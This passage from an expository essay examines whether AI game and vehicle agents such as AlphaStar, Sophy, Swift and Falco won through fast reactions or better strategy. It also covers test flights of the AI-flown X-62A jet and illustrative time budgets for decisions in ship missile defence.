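To measure how fast people act in battle, Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals. Their fastest five-second periods were often around 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but mostly between 200 and 350 in combat. Some combat peaks were higher, but they all included training new units or clicking repeatedly to no purpose. Serral, then a top player, once reached 600 APM over ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM with battle orders alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, with no wasted clicks, and its peak was close to 500 or above in every game it won against MaNa.

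He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the matches, and thought AlphaStar probably won because of it. The evidence for the advantage is fairly good, even though he judged by eye which periods counted as combat, is not an expert player, and used a tool that could misplace events by a few seconds. Such errors could move the human range somewhat, but are unlikely to close the gap between 350 and 500. Whether AlphaStar would have lost without the advantage is much less certain, because nobody replayed the matches with a slower version.

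The matches show that a delay as long as human reaction time can leave a large speed advantage in place. If AlphaStar gives 42 accurate orders in five seconds, a 350 ms delay only makes all 42 arrive about a third of a second later. That matters when a player has to respond to a surprise, but much less in a battle that the player has chosen to start.

AlphaStar also had an easier view of the game. A person sees one part of the map in detail and has to move a "camera" to see another, while AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map. It gave its orders as coordinates, so it never clicked on the wrong thing. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera and was almost as strong in the company's internal ratings. MaNa beat that version in a live match on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced the earlier results.

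That loss is weak evidence about the camera's effect. The version MaNa beat had trained for seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten him. Korzekwa notes that the agents TLO faced had also trained for about a week, and had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later played MaNa. MaNa had also found an attack that the program handled badly every time, and it is unclear whether the earlier versions had the same weakness.

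### The limits DeepMind imposed in 2019

DeepMind worked out the limits for the next version, which Vinyals and colleagues describe, with professional players and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and moving it counted as an action. Some information about enemy units outside the camera view was hidden, and AlphaStar could give certain orders, such as where to build, only inside the view. It still received a list of units rather than a picture, and it could select any group of its own units wherever they were, which people do less flexibly.

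The new action limit was 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, which is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. The game's own counter measures something different from the limit. By its count of effective actions, AlphaStar's highest rate as Protoss was 587 a minute, far below the 1,814 recorded for people playing Protoss. AlphaStar's average was slightly higher than theirs, at 187 compared with 165. In replays that players had published of games against AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat.

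The limit on response time was looser. Network and computing time added about 110 ms between an observation and the resulting action, less than half a typical human reaction time. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 ms later. If every wait lasted 370 ms, AlphaStar would observe an event on average 185 ms after it happened and act 110 ms later, for a total of 295 ms. Waits of varying length would make this average longer. But AlphaStar could choose short waits when it predicted trouble, so only the 110 ms was unavoidable.

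This version played anonymously on the game's European server, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Vinyals and colleagues report that it ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players with each of the three races. Its highest rating was 6,275, as Protoss, compared with about 6,336 for TLO. So the restricted AlphaStar was about as good as a strong professional, whereas the December version had won all ten of its games against two strong professionals. One would expect such a drop if speed had contributed a lot to the earlier wins, but the newer version also had to learn all three races, several maps and the use of a camera.

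Vinyals and colleagues tested the camera and the action limit separately. An agent trained only on human games beat StarCraft's best standard computer opponent in 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it. To test the action limit, they trained agents under different limits and rated them by their results against a set of other agents. On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the standard computer opponent is rated 603.

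| Limit, as a share of the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the permitted number of actions made almost no difference, and agents allowed more actions than normal did worse. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that a fast agent may spend its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. These agents trained for less time than the full AlphaStar and played only against programs, on a single map with a single race. Extra speed may well help more against a person, who cannot match it.

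TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, said that the new version played very differently from the one he had faced. He said its control was precise without seeming superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He is well placed to judge this because he played both versions, but he also co-wrote the paper, so his assessment is not independent.

### Aim and response time in Capture the Flag

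Delaying a machine's responses also does not remove its advantage in accuracy. DeepMind measured accuracy in Capture the Flag, a team mode of the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Players can "tag" opponents by shooting them, which sends the opponents back to their own base.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents that saw only the picture on the screen and the points they scored. They then mixed these agents with 40 human players in a tournament. The agents won more often than the people did. The preprint gives these measurements:

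| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time from seeing an opponent to firing (ms) | 258 | 559 |
| Time from seeing an opponent to a successful tag (ms) | 233 | 627 |
| Tagging accuracy (%) | 80 | 48 |
| Tags made at long range (%) | 0.5 | 17 |

These times are longer than the simple reaction times of a button test because they include turning until the opponent is near the centre of the view and any time spent deciding whether to shoot. People have the advantage in the last row. The agents' picture was only 84 by 84 pixels, which probably made distant opponents hard to hit.

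Response time did not differ significantly between the strongest fifth of the 40 human players and the rest. Something else probably made those players better, although a group of eight is too small to detect a slight difference in response time.

Jaderberg and colleagues then tested how much the agents' shooting mattered by impairing it. When they reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. When they lengthened the agents' average time to a successful tag, the win rate did not change up to 375 ms, but fell to 85% at 448 ms.

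The experiment impaired only the agents' firing, so they could still see, turn, dodge and run for the flag at full speed. The result therefore doesn't show the effect of a general 375 ms or 448 ms delay. The opponents were scripted bots of medium skill, and the agents had no chance to retrain to adapt. Even 448 ms is much faster than the 627 ms that people took. The experiment does show that the agents could tolerate some loss of shooting speed against weak opposition.

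The next year, *Science* published the work as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, and *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) summarised a further, cleaner test. Its agents observed everything 267 ms late and had trained with this delay from the start. Strong human players won 21% of their games against them, and intermediate players won 12%. In 2018, two professional game testers had won 25% of their games against the undelayed agents after twelve hours of practice. Testers who looked for weaknesses in the delayed agents won 30%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but if the agents' faster reactions had been the main thing holding people back, the testers should have gained more than five percentage points from the delay.

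The delay also seems to have brought the agents' shooting close to human speed. If nothing else changed, the 267 ms delay would have raised their time between seeing an opponent and firing from 258 ms to 525 ms, compared with 559 ms for people. In line with this, the delayed agents made about as many tags as people did. However, they picked up, captured and recovered flags more often.

PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reported that the delay had not fully levelled the playing field. This treats the agents' continued success as evidence of unfairness, but that success could equally mean they were better at capturing flags, which the contest was meant to test. Equal tag counts favour that explanation, though the agents may have kept some advantage in accuracy or in handling several things at once.

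### Whether speed can be separated from strategy

In practice, speed and strategy each affect how much the other contributes to a win. The argument for slowing automated responses relies on the assumption that their contributions are separate, so that one can remove speed and measure strategy alone.

Speed is of little use to a program that plays badly. Before AlphaStar, many StarCraft bots acted tens of thousands of times a minute or viewed the whole map at once, but Vinyals and colleagues note that none had beaten a professional or even a good casual player. Still, speed can make up for weak strategy. According to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), AI players in strategy games often reason less well than people and compensate by watching the whole map and controlling many units at once. A small gain in speed may therefore not help a very poor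 program but decide the game for a moderately good one.

Speed also affects which strategy is best. A player who can control every unit separately can rely on an army that a slower player would waste. If developers slow a fast program only after training, it will keep choosing plans that suit its old speed. If it trains with the limit in place, as the delayed Capture the Flag agents did, it learns a different strategy. The contest then measures how well the program can decide at human speed, which is still worth knowing and closer to what a human player does, but it no longer measures how well the original strategy would work without the extra speed.

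Matching both reaction time and action rate may not produce an even contest either. In *Honor of Kings*, a game in which teams of heroes fight each other, AI agents usually respond in 193 ms and average 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top professionals. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which 30 experienced players each joined a team of agents. The researchers increased the agents' response time to 320 ms to bring their performance down to that of high-level human players.

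The researchers in that experiment used the delay to create teammates of a certain strength, so it makes sense to adjust it until the results match. Doing the same in a comparison of strategy would ruin it. If the experimenter keeps adding delay until the person and the program win equally often, the program may have a better strategy and a slower response, and the even score would not show either. To test strategy, the experimenter has to set the delay before the match, using measurements of people, and then accept the result.

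### Seven kinds of fairness

Reaction time is one of many differences between a person and a program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts these differences into seven dimensions of fairness. Most of the examples in the table come from AlphaStar.

| Dimension | What both sides would need to share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | AlphaStar received a list of units, while people see a picture |
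| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | AlphaStar could not misclick |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | In 2018, an AlphaStar agent could play up to 200 years of games in training |
| Knowledge | The same access to what others have worked out | AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games in 2019 |
| Compute | The same computing power, energy or cost | Each agent in 2019 trained for 44 days on 32 specialised chips |
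| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, stress and fatigue | Players of *Blade & Soul* needed breaks that the aggressive agent never gave them |
| Common sense | The same general knowledge of the world | A person assumes that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting |

An action delay affects only part of the output dimension. OpenAI Five had a response time of about 200 ms, and its critics mostly objected to other things. It had access to the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on them one by one. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who pointed out that the program interrupted spells and combined its heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite the delay. Some differences favour people, such as common sense and the sharper picture they had in Capture the Flag.

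Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and an AI can be completely fair, because a program that matched a person in every dimension would have to be practically a flesh-and-blood human who had lived a human life. They also point out that people hold machines to a standard they do not apply to each other. If a human player knows more openings or stays calmer under pressure, spectators admire that as skill, but they may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

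Their conclusion is hard to dispute, but it is a weaker objection to slowing than it first appears. They mainly dispute the claim that winning a game proves human-level intelligence, and they say explicitly that such wins can still be meaningful. A researcher who slows a program is usually asking a narrower question, such as whether it chooses better actions than a professional who has the same time to respond. Answering that question requires controlling for the differences that could change the answer. Whether the program feels fear matters only if fear affects the professional's choices in that match, and if it does, the researcher can say so or arrange a calmer match. Slowing can therefore help make the comparison valid even if the contest is not fair in every respect.

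It is hard to know which differences could change the answer. The 2019 action limit came from consulting professionals, because no accepted standard existed. Korzekwa found it hard to define human speed in battle even with a complete record of every order. He expects such comparisons to be even harder outside games, where there is often no record and no clear winner.

Some researchers try to give a program more of the limits that people have. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* describes an earlier proposal that gives an agent a delay, operating errors, tiredness, and confusion when many enemies suddenly surround it. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) divides an agent's delay into thinking time, mechanical delay, and a recovery period before it can think again. Each varies in length from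 moment to moment, with occasional long lapses like those in human reaction times, and the agent also fails to notice small changes in speed and direction. These limits are meant to create varied partners that behave like real players. When the aim is to compare strategy, however, each extra limit adds another number that the researcher has to estimate, and a wrong estimate could decide the match.

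### Whether speed is part of the skill

One can also argue that a contest should not measure strategy alone. StarCraft players practise for years to act quickly, and audiences admire them for it. If speed is part of the skill among people, it seems arbitrary to slow a program down and then say it has been tested at StarCraft.

Human tournament rules suggest a partial answer. Canaan and colleagues mention that organisers have disqualified players for using a mouse programmed to carry out a series of actions. The players' community therefore counts speed as skill when it comes from the player's own hands, but as cheating when a device supplies it. A program has no hands, so one can argue either that all its speed is its own or that all of it comes from a device. A similar question arises in football between people and robots. Peter Stone and colleagues, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, want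 rules that preserve the essence of the game, under which robots could not run much faster than people. Without such rules, a win might not persuade many people that the robots had beaten humans at football.

Another defence of speed comes from Haomiao Huang, whose view Canaan and colleagues also report. Huang argued that it was good for AlphaStar to build its strategy around its advantages because the research is meant to help with real problems. Canaan and colleagues agree that acting very often and taking in a lot of information may be extremely useful outside games, even if it seems unfair within them. This is a sound reason to test the program at full speed, but a win at that speed shows only that the whole system can beat a person, not that it would plan better than a person in a task where quick actions don't help.

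A researcher who wants to study planning can avoid some of the trouble over exact human limits by setting the program's limits lower than necessary. The slowest winning player in Korzekwa's sample peaked at 215 actions per minute in combat, so a person can win at the highest level without going faster. If a program held to that rate, with a human view of the map and aim no better than a human's, still beats professionals, its speed can't be the explanation. A loss would be ambiguous, because the limits may have been too strict or the strategy too weak. The delayed Capture the Flag agents come close to such a test, although DeepMind's summary does not give their accuracy. In contests with real or simulated vehicles, the designers may want to demonstrate precise control, which a limit strict enough to isolate planning would remove.

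## Races and dogfights against human drivers and pilots

In a race or a dogfight, a program and a person can control identical vehicles, with the same limits on how well the tyres grip or how tightly the aircraft turns. A program may act 200 ms sooner, but it still has to wait for the car or aircraft to respond. A faster reaction may therefore help less here than in a video game whose characters change direction instantly.

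### Turning time into distance

The distance a vehicle covers before its driver responds is its speed multiplied by the response time. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a driver who responds 200 ms sooner starts braking 5 m earlier. At 300 km/h, the difference is about 17 m.

These distances matter only when something unexpected happens. A driver who knows the track chooses a braking point in advance and starts to move a foot early enough to brake there, so reaction time doesn't make the braking late. If the car begins to slide, reaction time does delay the driver's correction.

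An opponent's sudden move also has less effect than the 5 m suggests, because the opponent can't change course instantly either. If a vehicle starts to accelerate sideways at a constant rate a, its distance from its earlier path after a time t is

deviation = ½ × a × t²

A racing drone can accelerate at around five times gravity, or 49 m/s². After 40 ms at that acceleration, it is about 4 cm from where an observer would have expected it, and after 200 ms, about 1 m.

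A metre hardly matters on an open straight, but in close manoeuvres it can determine whether a competitor passes an opponent or hits them. Aiming is also sensitive to small errors, because the target is small and may turn at any moment. At the start of a race, the faster responder benefits from its full lead in response time, because nobody is allowed to anticipate the signal.

### *Gran Turismo* with and without a delay

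*Gran Turismo* is a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic physics. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a program to drive alone around a track as fast as possible. It responded in about 4 ms, while they put human reaction time at about 200 ms. On each of three combinations of car and track, the program beat the fastest recorded lap among tens of thousands of human players, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds.

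Fuchs and colleagues then delayed the program's responses without retraining it. They suspected that training with the delay might be enough to reduce the loss in performance. Two years later, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a newer program, Gran Turismo Sophy, with delayed responses in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. Sophy normally responds in 23 to 30 ms. The first four rows of the table come from the earlier program and the last from Sophy, on a different track.

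| Added delay (ms) | Trained with the delay? | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | No | Almost unchanged, faster than the best human lap |
| 50 | No | 0.3 seconds slower, still among the ten best human laps |
| 100 | No | 1.4 seconds slower, after braking too late and touching a wall |
| 150 | No | More than 6 seconds slower, with frequent collisions |
| 100, 200 or 250 | Yes | Faster than the best human lap |

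A 50 ms delay slowed the program by twice its 0.15-second lead over the best human on that track. But the program was still braking at points that suited a 4 ms response and had not been able to learn new ones, so the first four rows of the table don't show that it won only because it reacted faster. Sophy was able to learn to adjust to its delay, and it remained faster than any human even when the delay was as long as a person's reaction time.

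Wurman and colleagues ran the test on the track where Sophy's usual lead over people was smallest. Sophy had beaten the professional Valerio Gallo by only 0.22 seconds in a match there, so losing even a little time to the delay would have made it slower than the best human. The test is therefore good evidence that Sophy did not need fast responses to set record laps, but weaker evidence about races, because Sophy drove alone and most surprises in a race come from other cars.

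Sophy seems to have gained most of its time from the path it took through corners. Igor Fraga, another champion, often braked later than Sophy and briefly caught up, but then could not take the corner as fast. After watching Sophy's laps, Gallo improved his best time from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, faster than Sophy's 114.249 in their match. Some of this improvement may have come from extra practice, but his reactions had probably not become much faster.

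The races against other cars also suggest that response time was not decisive. In July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese players, and the human team won by 86 points to 70. In October, after more work on its training, Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52. Its advantage in response time was about the same in both races. The new version also used a larger network, which if anything would have slowed its responses slightly.

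Sophy had other advantages in these races. It received the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, while people had to use mirrors or turn the view. It also received the load on each tyre. But people could change gear and adjust the traction control, which Sophy could not, and they could steer more smoothly. Sophy acted only ten times a second, and Wurman and colleagues found that acting more often brought no substantial improvement. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later agent that drives from camera images, which is closer to what a human player does.

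Fast computing has been less useful in real cars. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), the best driverless car in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's first event, in 2024, was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. Lap times fell sharply in the second season. A real driverless car has to estimate its position from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and its grip from how it behaves. Because these estimates can be wrong, it has to leave a margin for error, and a quick response can't make up for that.

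### The Swift drone

Drone racing tests machines and people in real vehicles at a much lower cost than car racing. Human pilots steer through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built an autonomous drone called Swift and raced it against three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Each race was three laps of a 75 m track with seven gates.

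Kaufmann and colleagues gave both sides drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track. Some differences remained:

| | Swift | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Time from sensing to action (ms) | 40 | 220 |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 |
| Sense of acceleration | From an onboard sensor | None, since the pilot is not in the drone |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and had a winning record against each of the three pilots. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the record alone doesn't show that Swift was better. Its lap times are stronger evidence of its speed. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the fastest by a human pilot.

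At 22 m/s, roughly the highest speed on the track, a drone travels 4 m in 180 ms, the difference in response time. The difference had its clearest effect at the start, where Swift took off 120 ms before the human pilots on average. This lead was smaller than 180 ms, perhaps because the starting signal was a sound and people react faster to sounds than to images. The 120 ms lead could account for about a quarter of the half-second difference between Swift's fastest race and the fastest human race.

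Swift also gained time in tight turns, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because it planned further ahead. Human pilots plan about one gate ahead, while Swift's training rewarded it for progress over a longer stretch. In the hardest manoeuvre, a downward half-loop through two gates, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. This is consistent with Swift planning better, since pilots who were only slower to react would not be expected to lead in any part of the manoeuvre. Faster responses may also have helped Swift in tight turns by letting it correct small errors sooner.

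Eight of Swift's ten losses came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. Swift could not detect the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. The slower human pilots adapted better in this respect, since they could slow down and fly safely when they had a clear lead.

### Human pilots against drones in 2025 and 2026

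Swift's developers organised its races, but in April 2025 an independent competition in Abu Dhabi put the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots into one knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The drones had to fly twice through 11 gates, each 1.5 m wide.

The organisers supplied the AI teams with autonomous drones, each with one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and banned outside help with positioning. Teams could not measure the track precisely or change it. Both AI and human pilots therefore had to fly mainly by what a camera on the drone showed them. These rules made the AI teams comparable with each other, but a close comparison with people would also need matched drones, as in the Swift races.

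MonoRace sent commands to its motors 500 times a second and reached 28 m/s. It beat three human world champions in a row, none of whom recorded a finishing time against it. MonoRace finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59 seconds, but it also recorded no time in the final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

The organisers started the clock only when a drone passed the first gate, so a quick reaction to the starting signal can't explain this difference of more than two seconds. Quick corrections during the flight may explain some of it, but better planning or human pilots' choice to fly cautiously may also contribute. Separating these causes would require training the same drone with a human reaction delay and racing it again, as Wurman and colleagues did with Sophy in simulation.

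MonoRace's developers also had to balance speed against reliability. Their most reliable controller completed 88% of its 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. The controller that won the time trial for AI teams completed five of seven flights. Both of its crashes happened when the drone accelerated so hard that its motion sensor reached its limit and gave false readings. Responding quickly to false readings doesn't help, so the developers had the drone rely on a model of its own motion whenever the sensor reached its limit.

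People were still faster in some comparisons. *On Your Own* (2025) tested an autonomous drone in arenas without external tracking equipment and reported an autonomous lap of 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for a human pilot. In January 2026, MinChan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone in the best-of-nine final of the second Abu Dhabi championship, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. The drone belonged to TII Racing, whose lap of 12.032 seconds was the fastest by any AI team at the event.

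An Arabic-language report in Khaleej Times describes how Kim won. He often let the AI take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, with the score at four races each, the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could carry on after a crash but her team's drone could not. She also said that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with its camera and that turbulence from another drone could disturb its sensors.

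Kim's win shows that a quick response helps little when the machine can't deal with what happens next. Drones that recover from crashes and handle turbulence could remove this human advantage without responding any faster. Kim won by a single race, which doesn't show that people are better than autonomous drones in general.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US agency that funds advanced military research, held its AlphaDogfight Trials in simulation. Eight teams built AI pilots for the F-16 fighter, and the winner, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a small company. On 20 August 2020, Falco fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five dogfights. Banger had completed the US Air Force's advanced instructor course and flown F-16s for more than 2,000 hours.

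Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes the conditions of the fights. Banger, the human pilot, sat in a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Falco, the AI, received exact information about both aircraft at all times. No real fighter has this, because a pilot has to find the enemy by eye or with sensors that can be wrong. The simulation also helped Banger by sparing him the strong forces that press on a pilot in tight turns. He could change his tactics between fights, while Falco was not allowed to learn during the event.

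An aircraft did damage without having to fire a gun, by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary 1° cone extending 3,000 feet (914 m) from its nose. If 1° is the full angle, the cone was about 16 m wide at the far end and 5 m wide at a third of that distance. This rule rewarded very steady aim, which DARPA's commentators called superhuman.

Much of Falco's success came from its head-on attacks. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in the rounds against other programs, Falco turned straight towards its opponent, fired as it approached, and veered off at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet (30 m) of a collision. US training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet (152 m) of each other and limit how close to head-on a gun attack can be.

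The simulation did not enforce these rules, and Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger was therefore free to attack in the same way, but he thought years of following the rules had given him habits Falco could exploit, because he was uncomfortable flying so close to another aircraft or taking such a shot.

### Speed, aim and risk in Falco's win

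Reaction speed, aim and willingness to take risks could each have contributed to the 5–0 score, but the evidence is strongest for aim. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, said that Falco won many of its fights with other programs when both aircraft were nose to nose. Both were doing damage, but Falco held its target in the cone for fractions of a second longer. This precision was possible because the simulation gave Falco exact information.

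Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while Bell thought many competitors did so about fifty times. A high rate of action therefore doesn't explain Falco's wins over other programs. Bell credited its accuracy to smoother control, which required it to plan about three seconds ahead.

Nobody measured how much Falco's response time helped it against Banger. The most direct test would have been to slow Falco to human reaction time, but the trials didn't include one. A quick response must have been useful when Banger turned unexpectedly, because an error of half a degree was enough for Falco to lose its target. But Falco could probably have predicted much of his flight path, since an F-16 can't change direction instantly.

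Response time also affects how risky an attack is. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 200 m/s each, so the distance between them shrinks by 400 m every second. It shrinks by 100 m during a human reaction time of 250 ms, but by only 12 m during a program's response time of 30 ms. The aircraft cover the 152 m of the safety rule in 0.38 seconds, so a person who waits until they are that close has almost no time to correct a mistake. The same attack is therefore riskier for a person than for a program, even if both are equally willing to take risks. In a simulation, however, neither would die in a collision.

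Bell acknowledged that the contest put the human pilot at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Javorsek said in The Next Web (2020) that the AI might also have been exploiting some quirk of the simulator that nobody had considered. The result shows that a program could beat an expert in a simple gun fight with perfect information. It is poor evidence that faster reactions would win a real air battle, in which both sides also have missiles, several aircraft and uncertain information.

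### Test flights with real fighters

After the trials, DARPA moved to real aircraft. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that AI began flying the jet in close-range combat manoeuvres in 2023, and that the jet faced an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Copp's (2024) *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* reports that in May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing another crewed jet. At that speed, an aircraft travels 49 m in 200 ms.

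The most recent X-62A tests addressed the unrealistic information Falco had been given. Earlier flights often used simulated data about the target. In April 2026, the aircraft instead carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. The sensor tracked a real T-38 jet and sent its readings to the AI, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin, which built both the AI and the sensor, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

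An intercept also differs from a dogfight because the AI has to reach a suitable position relative to the target, which takes longer than a last-moment turn and depends less on a quick response. A count of 27 intercepts can't show whether the AI was faster or better than a human pilot would have been with the same sensor.

People stayed on board during the tests. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* says that Air Force procedures require a human safety pilot, who can take over if necessary. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* identifies the two people on the 16 April flight as Rachel Kinard, research director at the Air Force Test Pilot School, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who commanded a test squadron.

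The X-62A can have software protections as well as a safety pilot. A second series of tests that month included rules to stop an AI from exceeding operating limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Software can enforce those limits without waiting for a person to notice the problem. The rules are useful mainly for dangers their designers can define in advance, such as breaching a minimum distance or altitude, while a safety pilot may also recognise trouble that no rule covers.

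The Air Force is extending this work to other aircraft. In July 2026, Stassis reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force had recently begun piloted flights and autonomy tests of another group of F-16s that AI can fly.

### Simulated opponents with human limits

Pilots also practise against simulated enemies. If the pilots are preparing to fight people, an air force has reason to give the simulated enemies human limits, so that the pilots don't learn habits that fail in combat.

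Suppose a trainee pretends to turn left and then turns right. A human enemy needs at least a quarter of a second to respond to the real turn, and may have committed to the wrong direction by then. A program that responds in 30 ms is almost unaffected. After enough failures, the trainee stops using the trick, although it would have worked against a person. The trainee may also learn to avoid any head-on approach because the program never misses.

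A delay would make feints useful again, but it wouldn't change the program's aim or information. AlphaStar's games were also still unequal despite a delay. A realistic opponent would also need human errors in aiming, sensors that can lose sight of the trainee, and a limit on turns that a pilot's body couldn't withstand. The delay should usually be longer than 250 ms, because an enemy pilot also has to choose how to respond.

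Sophy's training offers some support for this reasoning, although the trainee was a program. Wurman and colleagues found that racing only against copies of itself prepared Sophy badly for racing people. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would when entering a difficult corner. If Sophy had not been trained for this, it could hit the car from behind and receive a penalty. The researchers therefore added slower and less precise opponents to its training.

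Banger's experience is closer to military training. He believed that rules meant for safe practice still shaped how he fought when they no longer applied. This is one pilot's explanation for his own defeat, but he had been through the Air Force's instructor course and knew the training well. His account suggests that an unrealistic simulator could also teach pilots habits that are hard to drop. A pilot who learns from Falco to pass within 30 m of an opponent might do the same in a training flight and risk a real collision.

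Still, people can learn from a machine they can't match. Fraga and Emily Jones, another *Gran Turismo* champion, both said they had learned faster ways through corners from Sophy, and Gallo's lap time improved after he saw it drive. But they were copying a route around a fixed track, which a driver can follow with human reactions. A pilot can't copy an attack that depends on responding in 30 ms. A superhuman program may therefore be useful for demonstrating a manoeuvre even when it is a misleading opponent.

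The case for human limits also depends on the enemy being human. Banger said he would gladly let an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot that made him uncomfortable, and an enemy could make the same choice. Pilots who may meet such aircraft need practice against opponents that respond at machine speed but have the sensors and physical limits of a real aircraft. An air force could use both human-limited and machine-speed opponents and tell trainees which to expect.

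Researchers could test this reasoning directly by training one group of pilots against a program with human limits and another against the same program without them. Both groups would then fight experienced human pilots and autonomous aircraft in the simulator. If the reasoning is right, the first group should do better against people. The second might do better against machines, unless the unlimited program won so quickly that the pilots learned little.

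## Missile defence and the time available for a human decision

A ship can't outrun a missile, so its crew has to decide before the missile arrives whether to fire. The time available runs from when the missile is detected to the last moment at which a response still works. For a fast missile flying low over the sea, this can be less than half a minute, and tracking and identifying the missile use up part of it.

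### Calculating a time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is quite close. The distance at which it comes into view, called the radar horizon, is about

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 km. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 32 seconds at 850 m/s.

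The crew can't use all of this time. An interceptor, the missile that the ship fires in defence, has to fly out and hit the attacker far enough away that the debris falls short of the ship. The time budget is therefore

time budget = (D − m)/v − m/u

where D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, m is the shortest acceptable distance for the hit, v is the missile's speed and u is the interceptor's average speed. In the table, m is 5 km, u is 1,000 m/s, and tracking and identification take 10 seconds. These values are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship.

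| Time left (seconds) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Until the missile reaches the ship | 92 | 32 |
| Until it is 5 km away | 75 | 27 |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight (the time budget) | 70 | 22 |
| After subtracting tracking and identification | 60 | 12 |

With 12 seconds, a crew has plenty of time to press a button but very little to find out whether an unexplained object is a missile. With 60 seconds, the crew could wait for more radar readings and perhaps ask another ship.

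The crew may also want time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. If it takes 3 seconds to see whether the first shot worked, the crew has to launch against the slower missile within about 50 seconds of identifying it, instead of 60. Against the faster missile, the ship gets one shot at most, however quickly the crew decides, because leaving time for a second would mean launching the first within 7 seconds of detection, before identification is complete.

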